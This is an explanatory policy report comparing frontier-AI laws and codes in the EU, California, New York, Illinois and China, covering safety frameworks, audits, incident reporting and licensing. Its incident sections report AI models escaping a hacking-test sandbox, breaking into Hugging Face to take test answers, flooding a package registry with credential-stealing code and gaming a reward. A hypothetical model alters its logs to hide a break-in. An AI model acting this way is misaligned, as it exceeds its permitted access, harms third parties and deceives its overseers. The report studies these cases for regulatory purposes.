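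About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the Code gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55 until formal European standards exist, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information, and suggests that they compare their measures with those in the Code.

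This choice is Company B's most important compliance decision, since no state framework law covers the company yet. With $200 million in revenue, it probably can't afford to develop and defend an alternative method. The Code is demanding, but signing it is likely to be cheaper.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter California bill. It would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and switching off every copy of the model under their control. SB 53 has no such requirement.

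SB 1047, unlike SB 53, would also have regulated companies that rent out computing clusters. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computers for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to cut off the customer's access. These requirements resembled the identity checks that banks make on new customers, and they would have given the state a source of information about large training runs other than the developers.

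The third lost provision would have required each developer, from January 1, 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. According to the bill summary in LegiPlex, the attorney general could have obtained the unredacted audit report on request.

SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm". Under SB 53, a developer may release a model that its own staff consider dangerous, as long as its framework allows the release and its public statements are truthful.

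Newsom argued that SB 1047 would curtail innovation, as CalMatters reported, and convened a group of academics to suggest something better. SB 53 began in January 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and public computing. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that June. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, announced in a press release (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*) that he was expanding SB 53 on the basis of the group's recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* traces the bill's division of labor between companies and public bodies to the group's report.

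The July version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September, shortly before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The law firm Steptoe lists third-party audits and a "kill switch" among the provisions in earlier proposals that the final law lacks.

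Opinion has moved since then. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2026, however, it asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

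On December 7, 2026, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports the bill, summarizes it in *RTFB* as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". The bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, so Company B would become a frontier developer in California without training anything new. It would also treat AI systems that automate AI research as a source of catastrophic risk and add provisions on emergency shutdown. The state's attorney general is a co-sponsor, which is rare. As of December 2026, the bill is still a proposal and imposes no obligations on either company.

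### What auditors check and what they can see

An evaluator tests the model, for example by trying to get it to plan a cyberattack. An auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own documents require, mostly by reading records and interviewing staff. A company with a dangerous model could therefore pass an audit if it had fully followed a weak framework.

Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act's framework and transparency duties. The requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from disclosure to verification, since the California and New York laws and parts of the EU rules rely largely on developers' own reports.

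The Illinois General Assembly's text sets few conditions on who may carry out the audit. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that hires a few specialists could therefore qualify, as could a small research group. The state doesn't license or approve auditors. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result.

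The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer clearly counts. It is less clear whether a firm could audit the developer while also selling it consulting services, or after accepting the free credits that developers often give outside researchers to run their models.

Expertise is also scarce, and experts move between government and AI companies. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but an Illinois auditor will have to recruit from the same small group. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the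 pitfalls.

Auditors in Illinois get access to all materials they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of everything the company published. For security, the company may require auditors to read documents on its premises, forbid them to copy or remove anything, restrict their notes and bind them to secrecy. These rules make sense for a document that describes how to get past a model's safeguards. But if a company applied them to everything, an audit would take much longer and the auditor would have little evidence to show afterward.

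The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. It must also cover the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the company can still redact it on the usual grounds, which makes the Illinois act weaker on this point than SB 1047 would have been.

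The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Professional bodies developed such standards for accountants over decades, but nobody has yet written a comparable set for AI safety frameworks, so the first auditors will have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the first public reports may not appear until late 2028.

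Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to identify possible auditors before 2028. It notes that Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its own only if that regime also requires independent audits, a condition that California and New York don't set.

The EU Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test each systemic-risk model, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the external test in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full risk assessment. The second is when the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

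The first exception depends on the company's own comparison between two models, and a new model that looks like a modest upgrade can still have an ability its predecessor lacked. The second exception is understandable because there are so few evaluators, but a company could abuse it by offering such poor access or low pay that nobody suitable applies.

California's AB 1 would go furthest by placing evaluators inside the companies. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. An evaluator present during development could raise a problem before release, whereas an Illinois auditor may find it a year later.

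| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025 |
| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; auditors in full | AI Office in full; the public in summary where useful |
| Outside check | Company describes its own use of third parties | Same as California | Yearly compliance audit | Independent model evaluation, with two exceptions |
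| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff, with added court remedies | None in the act | Safety staff, without the added remedies | Under a separate EU directive |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | One-time notice to the Commission for each model |

### How well company frameworks do

Most of the large developers had frameworks before any law required one, and the early ones were weak. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or stated which capabilities would make them pause development.

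SaferAI's scores don't measure compliance with SB 53, which requires much less. A framework could score badly and still address all ten topics in the statute. According to the Carnegie Endowment, as California puts the law into practice, it must still decide how detailed a framework has to be.

Whether companies follow their frameworks is harder to judge. In an early dispute, reported by Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from doing things such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The model had reached the high-risk threshold, but according to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

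OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and it believed this model lacked the latter. It had published this interpretation in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI may well be right about what it originally meant, but it wrote both the ambiguous sentence and the interpretation that allowed the release.

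The main complaint about framework laws is that companies write the standard by which the state judges them. This may even reward weak standards. A company with a precise and demanding framework can break it in many ways, each a potential violation, while a company that promises only to "consider" safeguards can hardly break its framework at all. A careful lawyer will therefore advise the safety team to promise less.

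Defenders reply that publication makes a company's promises enforceable. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework faced bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had deceived its customers. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to show only that the company failed to do what it promised in its framework, not that anyone was deceived or harmed. The Carnegie Endowment adds that companies have much of the relevant expertise, and that legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work. Publication also lets outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report.

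The reply is convincing where a framework makes specific promises. It is much less convincing where the wording is loose, because a court would probably hesitate to penalize a company for following a reasonable reading of its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project can't. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on whether New York's new office, Illinois's auditors or competitors' example leads companies to write more precisely.

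### How compliance goes wrong

Vague thresholds are probably the most common problem. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI defined high cyber capability partly as the ability to automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Two honest testers could disagree about whether a company's network was reasonably hardened, and so about whether the safeguards applied. The EU Code requires measurable tiers, which should reduce this problem because a company would have to specify the test and the score.

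Companies can also heavily redact the documents they publish. A company can plausibly call its test methods a trade secret and withhold the weak points in its safeguards on public safety grounds. These two grounds could cover most of what a critical reader wants to know. SB 53 has no procedure for the state to review redactions before publication, so an excessive one will stand unless the attorney general challenges it.

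Companies can also change a framework just before a release that would have violated the old version. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it met its security standard for such models, but it had relaxed that standard about a week earlier. The revised standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change, and there were reasonable arguments for it, since few companies can stop a skilled employee from stealing files.

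Because SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish changes to their frameworks, a company could release a model under a looser standard before disclosing that standard. Suppose Company A raises its cyber threshold on March 1, releases a model on March 3 that the old threshold would have blocked, and publishes the new framework on March 31. Under the literal text, A has met every deadline. The attorney general might argue that leaving the old framework on the website during March was misleading, which would itself be a violation. Requiring companies to publish changes before they take effect would close the gap.

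### Product security rules and platform audits

By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act itself sets the security requirements that software makers must meet. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027. A product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must protect data from unauthorized access and be able to receive security updates. The manufacturer must list the product's software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide free security updates for at least five years.

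Before selling a product, the manufacturer must also show that it meets the requirements and attach the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods. Manufacturers assess most products themselves. Operating systems, browsers and password managers need an outside assessment unless the manufacturer follows approved European standards or certification. Firewalls always need an outside assessment. Most software makers will therefore still check their own work, so the main difference from SB 53 is who writes the requirements.

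Lawmakers could do this for software because engineers largely agree on what a secure product looks like, and a missing update mechanism is easy to spot. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier models. No agreed test shows that a model won't help someone build a weapon, and a list from 2024 would have missed much of what models can do in 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products such as an app that a customer installs, along with the remote services the app needs to work. It doesn't cover stand-alone cloud services, and it probably doesn't cover API access to a model.

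Cloud companies already undergo a private version of the framework audit. American business customers often ask them for a SOC 2 report, for which an accountant tests the security controls the company has described. The accounting profession sets the general goals and the company chooses the controls, much as a frontier developer chooses its safeguards.

The EU's Digital Services Act contains the closest public counterpart to the Illinois audit. Very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their duties under the act, including those on systemic risks such as illegal content. The rules on independence are much stricter than in Illinois. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services on the same subjects in the previous 12 months and must promise not to in the following 12. The platform must change auditors after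 using the same one for ten consecutive years.

The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will fix the problems or justify doing something else. The platform may remove confidential material from the published report, but the Commission receives the complete version. Illinois officials have no comparable right to see an unredacted report.

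Large accounting firms did most of the platforms' first audits, which were published in late 2024. Those auditors also faced vague standards, because the Digital Services Act requires "reasonable" and "effective" measures against systemic risks without defining either term. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor decides whether they are good enough. An Illinois auditor has less freedom. If Company A sets a weak threshold in its framework and keeps to it, the auditor can recommend a better process, but the Illinois act gives no clear basis for finding that A failed to comply.

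## Reporting to governments

Framework laws mostly require companies to publish documents. Other duties require them to tell a government directly that they are training a large model, that a company or model exists, or that something has gone wrong. As of December 2026, no American rule requires a company to report a training run, while the EU requires notice of large models. Incident-reporting duties apply in California and the EU and start in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027.

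### Large training runs

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any American company that was using, or intended to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense.

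The companies had to describe the training, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and hand over the results of safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and capacity. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Company A, but not Company B, would have had to report its training run.

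Commerce began with surveys in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports, including any training runs a company planned for the next six months. Critics objected that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act for military supplies, not commercial software. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty before Commerce had finished the rule.

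The U.S. federal government now learns about a large training run only from what the developer chooses to share. The state laws don't replace the former federal reporting requirement, because they don't require developers to disclose that they have started a run.

### Companies and models

The two-week notice that providers must give the European Commission partly serves the same purpose as the American order, because a provider usually knows before training begins that its model will pass 10^25 operations. The notice must include information showing that the model meets the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current while protecting trade secrets.

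If a provider doesn't report a model, the Commission can still designate it after learning about it another way. But the AI Act doesn't require chip sellers or cloud companies to report large customers, so the Commission depends heavily on providers' honesty.

New York and Illinois will register companies instead of models. Under the statutes, as published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. Illinois will publish the names of the companies that file. Neither statute requires developers to report the number of models or the compute used, although the agency in each state can ask for more information.

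The EU already required cloud companies to register. Under NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, they had until January 17, 2025 to give national authorities their contact details, a list of the countries they serve and their IP address ranges. As with the American AI registers, the authority gets contact information but no description of what the company is building.

### What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts

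Incident duties for general-purpose AI are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted them by July 2025. California followed that September. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events, and New York and Illinois copied the definition:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
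- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole Company A's weights, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft until it caused a death or injury.

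The states differ more on timing. In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, but the statute doesn't define "discovers", so a company could investigate for weeks before concluding that it has discovered one. New York closes most of this gap by also starting the period once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. New York and Illinois both allow 72 hours, a much shorter period than California's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

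| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Determining that an incident occurred, or having grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Having grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
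| EU Code of Practice | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require a report within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police.

An incident report to a state can be very short. It gives the date, the reason the event qualifies and a "short and plain" description. California and New York will also ask whether the incident involved internal use. Updates are optional. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will get only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. With so few frontier developers, the states may find it hard to include much detail without revealing which company was involved.

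The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm.

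The first EU report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report analyzing the root cause is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. These deadlines come from the Code, so they don't bind a company that hasn't signed it. The Act itself only requires such a company to report "without undue delay".

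### The EU duty and its definition of a serious incident

The EU duty looks broader than the American ones, but it may be narrower than the Code suggests. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the research organization Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that the duty's scope depends on the Act's definition of "serious incident." It explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use. After ChatGPT came out, they added a section on general-purpose models that uses the same definition unchanged.

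Under that definition, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI's main test case is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), it was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models had no direct internet access, but they found an unknown flaw in the software that fetched code packages for them and used it to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face held the answers to the test, broke in with the help of stolen credentials, and took the answers from its production database.

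Read literally, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, one of the most serious AI incidents so far. Nobody was physically hurt, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and LawAI found no public evidence of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The Act also covers harm to property, but "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects.

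The European Commission tried to fix this in its guidelines by adding "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The phrase could easily be read to cover only attacks on the model. LawAI responds that the model can also be the attacker, since one of the guidelines' examples is a model copying out its own weights. The Code also covers breaches that resulted from a model's involvement, but neither the Code nor the guidelines are binding on a court.

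A second problem is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a proper report then had to cover the prototype too. If only unreleased models had been involved, the duty to report would have been much less certain. *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act gives LawAI's argument a little support because it mentions serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", but a recital only guides interpretation.

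OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. It did not report one from May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported LawAI's third case, a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty partly explains why OpenAI reported the first incident but not the second. Publicity may be another reason, because a company has little to lose by reporting an incident that is already public.

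LawAI wants regulators and courts to interpret the duty by its purpose, which is to keep the AI Office informed about dangerous models. That is probably the best reading, but it would be a weak basis for a fine, because EU courts expect penalties to rest on clear rules and a company could point to the literal wording of the definition. Clearer guidelines would help, but only an amendment would remove the doubt.

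The Commission's guidance has not yet settled the question. The law firm Freshfields notes that draft guidance on incident reporting covers only high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems have a separate reporting duty under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*. The Commission has also published a reporting template for systemic-risk models. The template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

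### Company A's model breaks into an outside system

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, Company A learns that its model escaped from a hacking test over the weekend. The model broke into a European software company's servers and copied a customer database. The model is already on sale in the EU, and Company A has signed the Code. Nobody is in danger. Company A calls the software company at 10 a.m.

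- **Monday, 9 a.m.:** The EU clock starts, because A knows its model was involved. Nothing is due in any of the three states.
- **Tuesday, 10 a.m.:** The victim owes its national authority an early warning if NIS2 covers it and the incident is significant.
- **Wednesday, 9 a.m.:** A's engineers discover that the model altered its logs to hide the break-in. The state clocks start if this meets the deception category.
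- **Thursday, 10 a.m.:** The victim owes its data protection authority a breach report under the GDPR and, if NIS2 applies, a fuller report under that as well.
- **Saturday, January 16:** A's first report to the AI Office is due, five days after Monday. Any New York and Illinois reports are due by 9 a.m.
- **Thursday, January 28:** Any California report is due.
- **Saturday, February 13:** A owes the AI Office an update if it filed on the last possible day and the incident is still unresolved.

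Without the altered logs, A would not have to report anything to the states. Even with them, its lawyers could argue that the deception did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 also has an exclusion for evaluations, but it applies only to the deception category, and only if the developer designed the test to provoke deception. A's test was about hacking, so the exclusion probably wouldn't help it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when it harmed Hugging Face.

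None of the AI laws requires Company A to tell the victim or the public, and no federal AI rule requires it to tell the federal government. If the same thing happened to Company B, it would have no reporting duties in the three states because its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If B had signed the Code, its EU duties would be the same as A's.

### How incidents stay hidden and how they surface

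The Hugging Face break-in became public because the victim noticed it. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it didn't know whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. It said its security team had also spotted the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack by the time the two companies made contact.

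Other facts emerged because people then started looking for them. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that, in a few cases, its models had used publicly exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services. Four of those accounts were part of the Hugging Face incident, and a few came from other tests. OpenAI said it would notify the services directly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company and other states asked it to preserve documents.

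The same article describes the earlier warning signs. During one training run, OpenAI's agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their proper tools weren't working. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a vulnerability to get at the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success. Regulators would have found this information useful, but it is hard to see which law required anyone to report it.

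Reporting duties also depend on how carefully a company monitors its own models. Every reporting deadline runs from something the company discovers, learns or comes to believe, so a company with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report. OpenAI ran its hacking test without the filters it uses on public products, and later concluded in a technical report that its production safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. LawAI wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that companies can't benefit from failing to look.

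California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers can propose a different schedule, and in New York the state must agree to it. These summaries could reveal a problem that falls short of a critical safety incident. But LawAI notes that a company that assesses its internal use less thoroughly will have less to send.

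The number of unreported incidents is hard to estimate. When KQED published its article in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The others may have had better containment, weaker monitoring or less willingness to disclose failures. LawAI suggests encouraging disclosure with a safe harbor like the one in aviation, where people who report certain mistakes receive some protection from penalties. This would probably bring in more reports, but regulators would need an exception for reckless conduct, or a company could avoid punishment for it by reporting promptly.

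### Data breaches, outages and near misses

Cloud and software companies have more reporting duties than AI developers, and most of their deadlines are shorter.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority; affected people too if the risk is high | Since May 2018 |
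| NIS2 | Significant incident at a covered company | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National authority or cyber response team | Since October 2024, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident in a product | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, then a final report | National cyber response team and the EU agency ENISA | Since September 11, 2026 |
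| SEC disclosure rule | Material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days after deciding it is material | Investors, through a public filing | Since December 2023 |
| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident in critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | US cybersecurity agency CISA | Depends on a final rule |

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its reporting deadlines do not bind companies in covered sectors, such as information technology and energy, until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for finalizing it, and moved its target to May 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR by extending its reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only when a breach is likely to pose a high risk.

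These rules also have gaps. The SEC rule covers incidents that threaten a company's own systems or data, so it applies more clearly to the victim of a rogue model than to the developer. If Company A were publicly listed, it could argue that the rule didn't apply because its model had harmed somebody else's systems. That argument would be weaker if the model had also broken through A's own internal security, as OpenAI's models did.

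Cloud rules can be exact about which incidents providers must report. Under the EU regulation that applies NIS2 to cloud providers, an incident is significant if it makes a service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if it causes a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Providers can check both thresholds against their logs and accounts.

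A data breach is also relatively easy to define. Under the GDPR, a breach has occurred once someone gains unauthorized access to personal data, even if nobody has misused it yet. A company can usually work out which records it held, who opened them and whom they concerned, though it still has to judge the risk to those people.

The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For an AI model, judging whether one could have happened depends on what the model would have done next and how much damage would have followed. Developers also deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests. If a model tries to open a blocked network connection during a test, this might be a near miss, or it might just show that the barrier works. A large developer could see thousands of such attempts. The Code doesn't require developers to report near misses separately,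 only to report any patterns that may be connected with a serious incident.

Cybersecurity law hasn't fully solved this problem either. NIS2 defines near misses in much the same way, as events that could have compromised data or services but didn't, and lets companies decide whether to report them.

California is now reconsidering its definition. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend changes to SB 53 that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI's proposal would make the definition work more like the one for data breaches. Whether or not anyone suffers harm, companies would have to report certain observable events, including theft of unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and a model getting around its developer's controls. They would also have to report any near miss they consider important to public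 safety, public health or national security.

The theft and cyberattack categories seem workable, since a company can recognize either without predicting what might have followed. Getting around controls is harder to define. It would cover the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but it might also cover the agent that copied the answer to its programming exercise. If models do this often, the state would need to set a minimum severity, or its emergency office would receive many reports of minor incidents such as cheating on tests.

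## Government permission before a model is released

Under the framework and reporting laws, the developer chooses the launch date, whereas under a licensing system it must wait for an authority's approval. The EU doesn't license models, although it can order a provider to withdraw one. China has something close to a license for public AI services. Americans disagree about whether the US now has one too, because OpenAI has waited for official clearance although no statute required it to.

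### What a licensing system needs

A company can plan around a license if the system has six features:

1. **A defined act.** The company has to know whether it needs permission to train a model, use it in-house, open an API or publish the weights.
2. **A standard.** Without one, the authority can refuse for any reason, or keep adding conditions.
3. **An authority.** Someone must be able to give a final yes.
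4. **A deadline.** A frontier model may lead its competitors for only a few months, so a slow answer can hurt almost as much as a refusal.
5. **Reasons.** A written explanation tells the company what to fix and shows others what to expect.
6. **An appeal.** Somebody who didn't make the decision, normally a court in the end, has to be able to overturn it.

A government can control releases effectively without most of these. But companies then can't prepare, and outsiders can't check whether the authority treats all companies alike.

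### China's security assessment and filing

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures require a security assessment and a filing from any service that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice covers nearly every public chatbot. Companies need this clearance to offer such a service to the public in mainland China. The measures don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

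The process has four main steps:

1. The provider tests its service against a technical standard. The version from February 2024, known as TC260-003, lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets.
2. The provider sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, together with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and details of its training data.
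3. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service itself. It can ask for changes before it passes the file to Beijing.
4. The national office makes the final decision and issues a filing number, which the provider must display.

For the tests, the provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second group includes questions about Chinese history and the political system, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political. A national standard with the same approach replaced TC260-003 in November 2025.

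By the CAC's count, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and 611 had done so by November 1, 2025. Another 306 applications had gone through a lighter registration for products that call an already filed model through an API. Baidu, one of the first companies to complete the process, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on August 31, 2023, after testing it with invited users since March.

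The CAC publishes the names of the services that pass but not those that fail, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. Under the standard, a service can fail because of its answers, its blocklist or its training data. A provider may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. The review therefore covers mostly prohibited content, and much less dangerous abilities such as hacking.

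The Chinese term for the procedure means "filing". Under China's licensing statute, only laws and certain high-ranking regulations can create a license. The Interim Measures are an agency rule, so the CAC couldn't formally have used them to create one. The statute guarantees license applicants a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and a right to have it reviewed, but a company stuck in the filing process has no clear claim to any of these. An older filing procedure for recommendation algorithms has a limit of 30 working days, but the CAC has published no limit for the generative AI assessment. Chinese lawyers tell clients to allow several months.

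### Executive Order 14409

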